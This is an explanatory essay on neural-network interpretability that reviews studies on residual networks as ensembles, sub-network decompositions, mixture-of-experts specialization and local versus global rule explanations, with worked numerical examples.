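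The main residual network had 54 blocks and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. Deleting any single block made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where deletion raised the error modestly. Deleting any layer of VGG, which has no skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. The residual network's error rose smoothly as more blocks were deleted. After ten deletions, 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths remained, about one in a thousand, and the error was around 20 per cent, compared with 6.1 per cent for the full network. The error also rose smoothly as the blocks were shuffled further from their original order.

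A committee's accuracy declines in the same gradual way as members leave, although Veit and colleagues acknowledge that residual networks are not strict ensembles. One reason is that the paths don't have separate outputs that can be added up. In the formula above, the second block receives a sum, and its output for a sum is generally not the sum of its outputs for each term. For example, if f₂(z) = max(0, z − 1), and y₀ and f₁(y₀) are both 0.6, the block returns 0.2 for their total but 0 for each alone.

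Most paths also matter little in training. More than 95 per cent of them pass through 19 to 35 blocks, but the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights, shrinks with every block it crosses. Almost all of the gradient comes from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 per cent of all paths. Veit and colleagues trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, so that nearly all paths were short. Its error was 5.96 per cent, not significantly different from the full network's.

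Deleting blocks does so little harm partly because short paths are important and are more likely to survive. Deleting d of n blocks leaves a fraction C(n − d, x)/C(n, x) of the paths that pass through x blocks. For example, deleting ten of 54 blocks leaves 34 per cent of the paths through 5 blocks, 8 per cent of those through 11, and 0.04 per cent of those through 27.

These paths resemble a committee because no gate selects among them. Highway networks, a related design, have a gate t in each block, and the block's output is f(y)t(y) + y(1 − t(y)). Because t depends on the input, different images can take different paths. Veit and colleagues treat a residual network as the case in which t is always 0.5.

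The deletion tests do not rule out specialists, however, because they measure only the overall error. Deleting a block that mattered for 1 per cent of the photographs could lower accuracy by at most one percentage point, which might go unnoticed. A better test would compare which photographs the network misclassifies after each deletion.

*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) further supports the committee view. A 14-layer network with ten correction functions side by side in each block had an error of 6.42 per cent on CIFAR-10. Two 110-layer residual networks with about the same number of weights had errors of 6.37 and 6.61 per cent. Many short paths can evidently match the accuracy of a much deeper network, but this does not show that the deeper network works in the same way. According to *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016), the ensemble behaviour changes during training.

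### Sub-networks that add up to the whole

Large networks can fit every training example, including mislabelled ones, and still do well on new data. So can a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each fit the training data closely but make different mistakes on new cases. Combining the trees cancels many of the mistakes. In *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018) looked for a similar group of classifiers inside a single network.

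Their networks had ten hidden layers of 100 units and chose between two classes by the sign of a score, which was a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. They divided each weight in that sum among several sub-networks. If a unit's weight is 0.9, for example, one sub-network might receive 0.5, another 0.4 and the others nothing. Because the shares add up to the original weight, the sub-networks' scores add up to the full network's score on every input. Averaging the scores gives the same class, since it does not change the sign.

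Many divisions satisfy this requirement, including the trivial one that gives every sub-network an equal share. Olson and colleagues therefore also required each sub-network to ignore a randomly chosen half of the 100 units and to classify every training example correctly. They used linear programming to find shares that met all the requirements.

Olson and colleagues first tried this on 400 points in a square. Points inside a small circle were always positive, and points outside it had a 15 per cent chance of being positive. The network classified 85 per cent of new points correctly, and a random forest classified 84 per cent correctly. They then split the network into eight sub-networks, which each classified 79 to 82 per cent of new points correctly. The average correlation between the sub-networks' errors was 0.6, low enough for the combination to do better than any single sub-network.

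On real data sets they used ten sub-networks. For tic-tac-toe boards, the correlation between the sub-networks' errors was about 0.25, and the full network beat its best sub-network on every split of the data into training and test sets. For a set of Australian credit applications, however, the paper's text reports that the best sub-network did 6 per cent better than the full network on average. The caption of the corresponding graph describes the figure as a ratio of errors, which would reverse the result.

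The procedure could not have found sub-networks that specialize in different regions of the input, because every sub-network had to classify every training example correctly. The researchers also chose the number of sub-networks, and a different random choice of ignored units would give different sub-networks. A successful split therefore shows that the last layer is redundant, but not that training built eight or ten classifiers. The redundancy is still informative, because no valid split existed in several experiments on networks with few hidden layers.

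The sub-networks share all ten hidden layers and differ only in how they weight the outputs of the last one. They are therefore not independent, and changing an earlier weight can alter all of them at once.

A NIPS reviewer of the paper (2018) called the requirement of perfect training accuracy a fundamental weakness, because that requirement would work very badly on some data sets. The reviewer also doubted the analogy with random forests. A forest gives its trees equal weight, while training tunes the weights that combine a network's units.

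Researchers can also deliberately build a committee from a trained network. Whitaker (2023), in *Neural Subnetwork Ensembles*, samples smaller "child" networks from a trained parent, usually trains them further, and combines their predictions. Whitaker notes that a sufficiently oversized network contains vast numbers of equally capable subnetworks, which fits the finding that different circuits can do the same job. The children are again committee members, because each one handles the whole task.

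### A definition of a successful split

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, set out formal conditions for when a trained network can be decomposed. Their method makes one part for each class. A part is a copy of the network in which a learned mask switches some units off, while the remaining weights keep their original values. Each part scores its own class, and the class with the highest score is the combined answer. In their experiments, a split succeeds if it meets three thresholds:

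1. Near the decision boundary, the combined answer differs from the original network's on at most 10 per cent of inputs.
2. For any two parts, the units they share are at most half of all the units that appear in either.
3. Each part leaves out at least 30 per cent of the original units.

The distance from an input to the decision boundary is hard to calculate, so Lee and colleagues use the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next highest. A photograph that scores 4.1 for "horse", 1.3 for "car" and lower for every other class has a margin of 2.8. They count the 20% of inputs with the smallest margins as near the boundary.

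To train the masks, they also create inputs that lie almost exactly on the boundary. They first alter an input step by step towards a different class until the network's predicted class changes. The altered input may be well past the boundary, so they test the midpoint between it and the original. They keep the half of the line whose ends are still classified differently, then repeat. Ten repetitions shrink the gap to about a thousandth of its original length.

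The table compares their masks with Wanda, an existing pruning method that ranks weights by their size and the activations they receive. All the results are for a small version of BERT, a language transformer. DBPedia-14 is a text data set with 14 classes, and AG News has four classes of news story.

| Method | Data | Disagreement near the boundary (%) | Largest overlap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
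| Learned masks | DBPedia-14 | 5.2 | 0.36 | Passes |
| Learned masks | AG News | 21.3 | 0.40 | Fails on agreement |
| Wanda, removing single weights | DBPedia-14 | 1.0 | 0.99 | Fails on overlap |
| Wanda, removing whole units | DBPedia-14 | 38.0 | 0.99 | Fails on both |

Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely preserve their decision boundaries when split, but that vision models often do not. The evidence for language is narrower than this conclusion, because it comes from one model that passed on one of two data sets. The two vision models, ResNet-34 (a residual network) and DeiT (an image transformer), were trained on CIFAR-10, and neither passed in any configuration. Masks that kept the parts distinct changed too many answers near the boundary, while masks that preserved more answers left the parts almost identical. The paper describes these failures but gives no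 figures for them.

Lee and colleagues suggest that BERT stores information about each class in a few class-specific units, while vision models spread it over features that many classes share. But the same BERT design failed on AG News, so the task must matter too.

Even the successful split separates the classes less cleanly than the thresholds suggest. Each of the 14 parts kept half of the units. Two randomly chosen halves would overlap by about 0.33, and the best possible arrangement of 14 halves would have an average overlap of 0.30. The largest overlap between parts was 0.36, so they were about as distinct as random halves, which does not show that each class had its own units. For one class, the part's own classification differed from the original network's on 50.7 per cent of inputs near the boundary, but the combined answer was still usually right because other parts' scores compensated.

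Each of these parts also corresponds to a class rather than a region of the input. If a network recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails, a single "ship" part would contain both strategies. Every part scores every input, so the combination again works without a gate. The thresholds also don't show whether one can change a part inside the original network. The parts share units there, so altering a unit for one class could change the scores of several others.

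### Why test accuracy is a weak check on a split

Earlier attempts to divide networks into modules relied mainly on test accuracy, according to Lee and colleagues. Accuracy can hide large changes near the boundary because most test inputs lie far from it. Among the fifth of AG News inputs nearest the boundary, the split changed 21.3 per cent of the answers. If it changed no others, only about 4.3 per cent of all answers would differ. Accuracy could change even less, because new errors and new correct answers can cancel out.

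The definition also limits the classifiers' overlap and size, because preserving the network's answers is not enough to divide it. Fourteen complete copies of the original network would preserve every answer. When Wanda removed single weights, it changed only 1 per cent of the answers near the boundary, but it kept almost the same units for all 14 classes.

The boundary test excludes the four-fifths of inputs with larger margins. Lee and colleagues prove that total disagreement is at most ε + δ, where ε is the limit on disagreement near the boundary and δ is the limit on the share of all inputs that lie far from the boundary and receive a different answer. The experiments estimate disagreement near the boundary but not δ, which remains an assumption.

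### What experts in language models specialise in

Mixture-of-experts language models have separate parts by design. Their gate, called a router, sends each token to a few experts, which replace a single MLP block. A token passes through several experts in layer after layer, so each expert contributes only a step towards the answer, unlike the experts of 1991. Researchers disagree about whether the experts specialize by subject.

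Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found little division by subject among the experts in three models. They grouped the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, into nine domains such as mathematics, law and biology. For each domain and layer, they listed the experts with the highest average routing weights. On average, the lists for two domains shared 87% of the experts that appeared on either list, which for lists of eight means more than seven in common. Wang and colleagues call the experts that rank highly across domains a "standing committee".

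By default, though, they recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions often end in the same format whatever their subject, which could make their routing similar. Averages over a domain can also hide narrower specialisms used in several domains.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) report experts of that narrower kind in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They collected the texts in which an expert contributed most to the model's running computation, and had a language model write a one-sentence label for the expert. A second language model used the label to predict whether the expert was active in new texts. Most labels scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. In the open model OLMoE, one expert closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and another continues legal and patent documents. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts handle fine-grained tasks,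 rather than specializing in broad domains or simply processing particular tokens.

They checked the labels for 30 OLMoE experts with new prompts. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for instance, an expert should become active at "the" and raise the score of "room". In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the expected word in its layer. On prompts written for other experts, it went unselected 80 per cent of the time. This is unremarkable, because OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so an average expert is idle for 87.5 per cent of tokens. The router also consistently selected the experts on their own prompts, which is better evidence for the labels. The check measured contributions without removing any experts, so it does not establish that they are separable.

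Another part of their argument is weaker. They sorted the model's vocabulary into clusters, varying the number from 10 to 5,000, and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from its layer's average. In late layers the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters, which they interpret as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. But finer categories tend to reveal larger differences for any expert, including one that covers all of biology.

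Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored the neurons within the experts of six models on texts such as chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. Each neuron's score was the size of its contribution, including the router's weight for its expert. They selected the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of their selected neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 per cent. Random selection would give about 6 per cent.

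Texts from one domain go to the same experts, which could explain part of this pattern. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the overlap expected from picking the same number of neurons at random within each expert. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher on average, so the samples also shared important neurons within experts.

These results help to reconcile the other two studies. Most experts contain neurons for several domains, but between 13 and 23 per cent of experts hold a disproportionate number of the neurons for any given domain, and the router favours those experts on that domain's texts. The format of a text also affects which neurons are selected. Multiple-choice and free-form texts with the same kind of content shared only 35 per cent of their selected neurons on average, so a "domain" found this way partly reflects the prompt's format.

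Neurons shared between domains make it harder to remove only one domain's part of the network. Zhou and colleagues report ablations showing that the model relies on a domain's top neurons, but some of those neurons are also important for other domains. Removing the whole set would probably affect those domains too.

Training can make the parts easier to separate. *EMO* (2026) requires all tokens in a document to use experts from one shared pool. The resulting model performs as well as ordinary mixture-of-experts models, and even small subsets of its experts remain effective when extracted. The subsets correspond to subject matter rather than to surface patterns in the tokens. *CORTEX* (2026) creates modules inside dense language models, which have no separate experts. It divides the weights into groups and uses the gradients from different domains to learn which groups belong to which module.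 Like example-tied dropout, both methods train for the separation, so neither result shows that such modules emerge in an ordinary network.

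## When local rules can be summarised as one global rule

The number of parts in a split often depends on the researcher's settings. Counting rules is difficult even when everyone agrees on what a network computes. "If the photograph has a tag, answer 'horse'; otherwise check for the shape of a horse" could be two rules or one rule with a condition. The gated formula y = Σ gᵢ(x)fᵢ(x) likewise combines any number of specialists into one expression. Conversely, a researcher can split a rule about the shape of a horse into one rule for indoor photographs and another for outdoor photographs without changing any answer.

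Deciding what counts as one rule poses the same problem computer scientists face in deciding what counts as one algorithm. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extremes. At one, every program is its own algorithm, so adding a comment to a program creates a new one. At the other, all programs with the same outputs are one algorithm, which would make the sorting methods Quicksort and Mergesort identical. According to the paper, any choice between these extremes is subjective.

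*When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) argues that no precise definition can capture the intuitive idea of "the same algorithm", partly because a series of small modifications can turn one algorithm into a quite different one with no clear point at which the change happens. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs, based on chains of changes that preserve what a program computes. If algorithms have no natural unit, rules inside a network probably don't either. A count of rules can still be informative if it comes with a stated set of allowed features and a test that the count could fail.

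### A rule that reverses its sign

Suppose the output is x₁ when g = 1 and −x₁ when g = 0. The two groups are equally common, and x₁ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 in each. The weight on x₁ is 1 in one group and −1 in the other, so the average weight is zero. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that x₁ is irrelevant, even though the size of the output always equals the size of x₁. Fitting a single linear model in x₁ and g does not help either, because the best fit is zero for every input.

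Adding the feature (2g − 1)x₁ reduces the two linear rules to one without changing the function. The factor 2g − 1 is 1 when g = 1 and −1 when g = 0, so the new feature equals the output, and one linear rule with a weight of 1 covers every input.

The choice of features must be restricted, however, or every ordinary network would count as following a single linear rule. Such a network computes its scores as a weighted sum of the units in its last hidden layer, so those units could serve as the features.

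Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, show the same reversal in fitted models. They generated 1,000 examples in which the weight on one feature was −5 or 5, depending on the sign of another, and fitted a model made of many decision trees. They then computed partial dependence, a common summary that sets one feature to a chosen value in every example, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. The averaged curve was nearly flat. When they drew a separate curve for each example, one group of lines rose and another fell.

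The effect also appeared in Boston house-price data. The averaged curve for home age was largely flat, but the predicted price tended to rise with age in areas where homes had more rooms than the median and to fall elsewhere. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) also warns about averages that combine opposite effects.

One remedy is to report how much the local effects vary around their average, which *RHALE* (2023) calls their heterogeneity. In the sign-reversal example, the average weight is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so reporting both shows that the local effects cancel out in the average. We still can't tell from these values whether there are two rules or one rule with a product.

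### Counting rules by the length of their description

One way to choose between several local rules and one global rule is to prefer the shorter total description, counting both the rules and the corrections needed to recover the exact outputs. Local rules then count as one rule if a single rule makes this total shorter. The rotation formula for modular addition easily meets this criterion because it replaces a list of 12,769 answers.

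The criterion is less useful when there are few rules. For example, "x₁ if g = 1, otherwise −x₁" is about as long as "(2g − 1)x₁", and which is shorter depends on whether the language has a symbol for conditions or for multiplication. With thousands of rules, the language matters less, because we can define a missing operation once and reuse it.

The length also depends on how much error one tolerates. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, approximated models with decision trees that have a linear model in each leaf. One of their test functions was

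y = x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃,

with each feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. The weight on x₂ is 4 + 3x₃, which changes gradually from 1 to 7, so no two values of x₃ share a weight. Suppose that a tree cuts the range of x₃ into k equal slices. The part of the output that its leaves miss has a variance of 1/k², and the whole output has a variance of 20/3. The share of the variation that the tree reproduces, R², is therefore 1 − 0.15/k².

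| Leaves (k) | R² from the formula |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.963 |
| 4 | 0.991 |
| 16 | 0.9994 |

The experiments agree closely. When the model being explained already included the product term, trees with about two leaves reached an average R² of 0.963 on test data, and trees with about 16 leaves exceeded 0.999. No number of leaves makes the tree exact, so it has no true number of local rules, but one linear rule is exact if x₂x₃ is added as a feature.

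In another of their functions, the weight on x₂ is −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on which of four groups an input belongs to, so a tree with four leaves can describe the function exactly. At one setting, two of the four tree-building methods produced four leaves in every run. The other two tended to split on x₂ itself, which does not define the groups, and produced many more leaves with a worse fit. A long list of rules may therefore only mean that the method chose poor splits.

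Finding the shortest description can be very hard. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer developed an algorithm in 2020 that converts a forest of decision trees into one tree of minimal size with identical outputs. They also proved that even checking whether a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. The minimal tree gives a definite count of rules, but only when they are written as a tree.

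### Whether the rules predict new inputs

A set of rules is not justified merely because it agrees with the network on known inputs. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that a tree can match a model perfectly by having one leaf for every possible input, which it likens to extreme overfitting. With ten yes-or-no features, that takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. A tree that memorises a limited sample in this way scores worse on new inputs, because a leaf that records one example may be wrong about the next.

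This test cannot distinguish between equivalent wordings, since "x₁ if g = 1, otherwise −x₁" and "(2g − 1)x₁" agree whenever g is 0 or 1. The result also depends on how common each group is. If g = 1 for 99 per cent of inputs, the single rule "output x₁" is exact on those inputs and looks nearly perfect, although it gives the wrong sign on the rest.

Two wordings of a rule can sometimes give different outputs on unusual inputs. Suppose g can also be 0.5, and replace the condition g = 1 with "g is at least 0.5". At g = 0.5 and x₁ = 0.8, the conditional rule gives 0.8 and the product gives 0. We could compare these with the network's output to see which wording extends better, but only if such inputs belong to the task. If g records whether a photograph has a tag, a value of 0.5 may be meaningless.

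### Two networks with the same outputs

Intervening inside a network can distinguish between methods that produce identical outputs. The two invented networks below both compute the sign-reversal function for x₁ between −1 and 1 and g equal to 0 or 1. Each has four hidden units, and R(z) stands for max(0, z).

- Separate network: R(x₁ + g − 1) − R(−x₁ + g − 1) + R(−x₁ − g) − R(x₁ − g)
- Correction network: R(x₁) − R(−x₁) + 2R(−x₁ − g) − 2R(x₁ − g)

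The table shows the output after setting some of the units to zero.

| Units ablated | Separate network, g = 1 | Separate network, g = 0 | Correction network, g = 1 | Correction network, g = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | x₁ | −x₁ | x₁ | −x₁ |
| First two | 0 | −x₁ | 0 | −2x₁ |
| Last two | x₁ | 0 | x₁ | x₁ |

In the separate network, each pair of units handles one group, so an experimenter can remove either rule and preserve the other. The correction network applies a general rule, "output x₁", and subtracts 2x₁ when g = 0. Removing the general rule changes the output for both groups. By this criterion, the separate network has two local rules and the correction network has a general rule with an exception, even though their outputs on the task are identical.

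The result still depends on what one measures. If only the sign of the output matters, −2x₁ and −x₁ are equivalent, and the correction network also seems to have two separable rules.

Causal abstraction is a more formal version of this approach. The researcher proposes an algorithm and decides which internal activations represent each variable. They then patch those activations, which is called an interchange intervention, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. For example, if a network stores the sign 2g − 1 and multiplies it by x₁, copying the stored sign from an input with g = 0 should reverse the output of an input with g = 1.

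The weak point is matching activations to variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves, under fairly weak assumptions, that any network can fit any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complex. In its experiments, nonlinear matchings reached over 80 per cent accuracy on interchange interventions even in networks with random weights. Allowing only linear matchings prevents this, but assumes the network represents the variables linearly. The intervention criterion therefore also needs a restriction on which features are allowed.

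Pîslar and Magliacane (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain a network by using different simple algorithms for different inputs. On GPT-2 Small fine-tuned on two toy tasks, this combination described the model more accurately than a single simple algorithm did. But the more inputs they tried to explain, the less accurately the algorithms predicted the effects of interventions, so how much of the model the algorithms describe depends on the accuracy required.

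### One tree as a summary of a network

People often want a readable summary more than a count. A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one over all inputs, and its fidelity is how closely their outputs agree. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) uses a single decision tree as the surrogate. To choose each new split, the method generates inputs that would reach that part of the tree and labels them with the complex model, so the tree can learn from many more examples than the original data contain.

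They measured fidelity on test data with the F₁ score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect agreement. For neural networks, the trees scored 0.997 on a skin disease data set, 0.956 on breast cancer and 0.842 on prostate cancer. The data sets had only 97 to 569 cases each, so these results may not carry over to large networks.

Bastani and colleagues suggest that a close approximation mirrors the complex model's computation. High fidelity alone does not support this, because the separate and correction networks have the same outputs but compute them differently. Trees extracted from the same model can also have noticeably different rules. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from a model of diabetes risk and compared them in pairs, only 67 per cent of corresponding branches matched on average, even with 20,000 generated inputs per split.

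*Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) reports that surrogate trees agreed with deep networks on an average of 89 per cent of examples. Those networks were trained with a penalty that encouraged tree-like behaviour, so the figure is not evidence that ordinary networks are equally easy to summarise.

### Covering a data set with a few local models

Another kind of summary selects a few local explanations. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and a method for choosing which explanations to show. The method scores each feature's importance by the absolute size of its weights across all explanations, then repeatedly picks the explanation that adds the most importance from features not yet shown. People who saw six explanations chosen this way were better at identifying the more reliable of two text classifiers than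 people who saw a random selection.

The method picks explanations to cover the important features, not all the ways the model uses them. In the sign-reversal example, suppose that each explanation lists only x₁, with a weight of 1 or −1. The absolute weights are equal, so after picking one explanation the method treats the other as redundant, and the user might never see the reversal.

Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki (2022), in *SLISEMAP*, try to cover the inputs themselves. SLISEMAP places each example on a two-dimensional map and fits a simple model for it, so that examples close together on the map can share a model. It does this by minimising

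Σᵢ Σⱼ WᵢⱼLᵢⱼ,

plus a penalty on large weights in the simple models. Here Lᵢⱼ is the error of example i's model on example j, and Wᵢⱼ is larger when the two are closer on the map.

For the function max(x₁, x₂, x₃), SLISEMAP sorted 99 examples into three clusters, whose local models were x₁, x₂ and x₃. The single rule "return the largest input" covers all three. For a convolutional network that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 3s, SLISEMAP produced roughly four clusters, and Björklund and colleagues conclude that about four linear models explain the network reasonably well. Some of these models detected the lower curve of the 3, while others compared pixels in the centre with those just below it.

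The number of clusters also depends on a setting that fixes the size of the map. All the examples share one model if the map is very small, and each has its own if it is very large. Björklund and colleagues chose a size at which the models fitted neighbouring examples well, so "roughly four" is a useful summary of the network at that setting.

*ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) reduces a large set of local explanations to a few, called proxies. One version of the method selects proxies to maximise coverage, the share of examples for which at least one proxy has an error below a chosen threshold. It repeatedly adds the proxy that covers the most new examples. This guarantees at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage, and in the paper's tests it came close to the best.

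The tests of ExplainReduce covered 12 data sets and several kinds of model, including four neural networks. In the main results, as few as five proxies had a test error close to or lower than that of all 500 local explanations, and adding more proxies helped little. On artificial data with four groups, each following its own linear rule, four proxies closely matched the original rules.

However, high coverage is weaker evidence than it seems, because each proxy only has to work on the examples assigned to it. Suppose a model outputs 1 or −1 at random. The two proxies "always 1" and "always −1" cover every example, because one of them always matches the known output. But they cannot predict a new output, because they provide only the simple specialists in the gated formula and not the gate that chooses between them.

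Seppäläinen and colleagues supply a gate by giving each new example the proxy of its nearest neighbour in the training data. This worked reasonably well overall, but on the Adult census data set a single linear model had a lower average test error than even the full set of local explanations. The local explanations did better on the training data, and the single model was within the error threshold for only about 60 per cent of examples. A full description of the proxies should also include the gate, so here it needs the training examples as well as five short formulas.

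### How far a local explanation reaches

A local explanation on its own supports a claim about one input and perhaps inputs close to it. The exact local linear classifier of a ReLU network holds throughout its activation region, but a researcher has to use a transfer test to measure how far an approximate explanation holds.

Suppose the explanation "the output is x₁" was found on an input with g = 1, and an error of up to 0.1 is allowed. The explanation is right for every input with g = 1. When g = 0, its error is 2|x₁|, which is within the limit only if x₁ lies between −0.05 and 0.05, as it does for 5 per cent of that group. The explanation therefore covers 52.5 per cent of all inputs. Reporting coverage for each group separately is more useful, because it shows that the explanation applies when g = 1 and mostly fails when g = 0.

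Björklund and colleagues measured how much of the data a single explanation covers on average, for each of several methods. They set the error threshold so that one linear model fitted to all the data would cover 30 per cent of it. SLISE, one of the methods, looks for the linear model that passes through the chosen example and fits as many others as possible.

| Data | SLISEMAP | SLISE | SHAP | LIME |
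|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Air quality | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Spam | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Particle collisions | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

None of the models in this comparison was a neural network, but the results show how much an explanation's range depends on the method used to produce it. For the spam classifier, SHAP and SLISE explanations both matched the model on the email they explained, but the SLISE explanations covered almost four times as many emails as the SHAP ones. A short-range explanation therefore doesn't by itself show that the model's own rule is local.

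Distance is also an unreliable guide to where an explanation applies. Seppäläinen and colleagues test each explanation on the five nearest neighbours of its example, which shows whether it still holds after small changes to the input. But in the sign-reversal example, the explanation stays exact when x₁ moves from −1 to 1 and fails for most inputs when only g changes. A better check is to state where the explanation applies as a condition on the input, such as g = 1, and then measure its error on new inputs that meet the condition and on others that do not.

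Even if a local model fits a new input well, the original model may not have used the same rule there. Björklund and colleagues give the example of max(x₁, x₂, x₃) when two features tie for the largest value. Two of the three local models then give exactly the right output, so we can't tell from the output which one applies.
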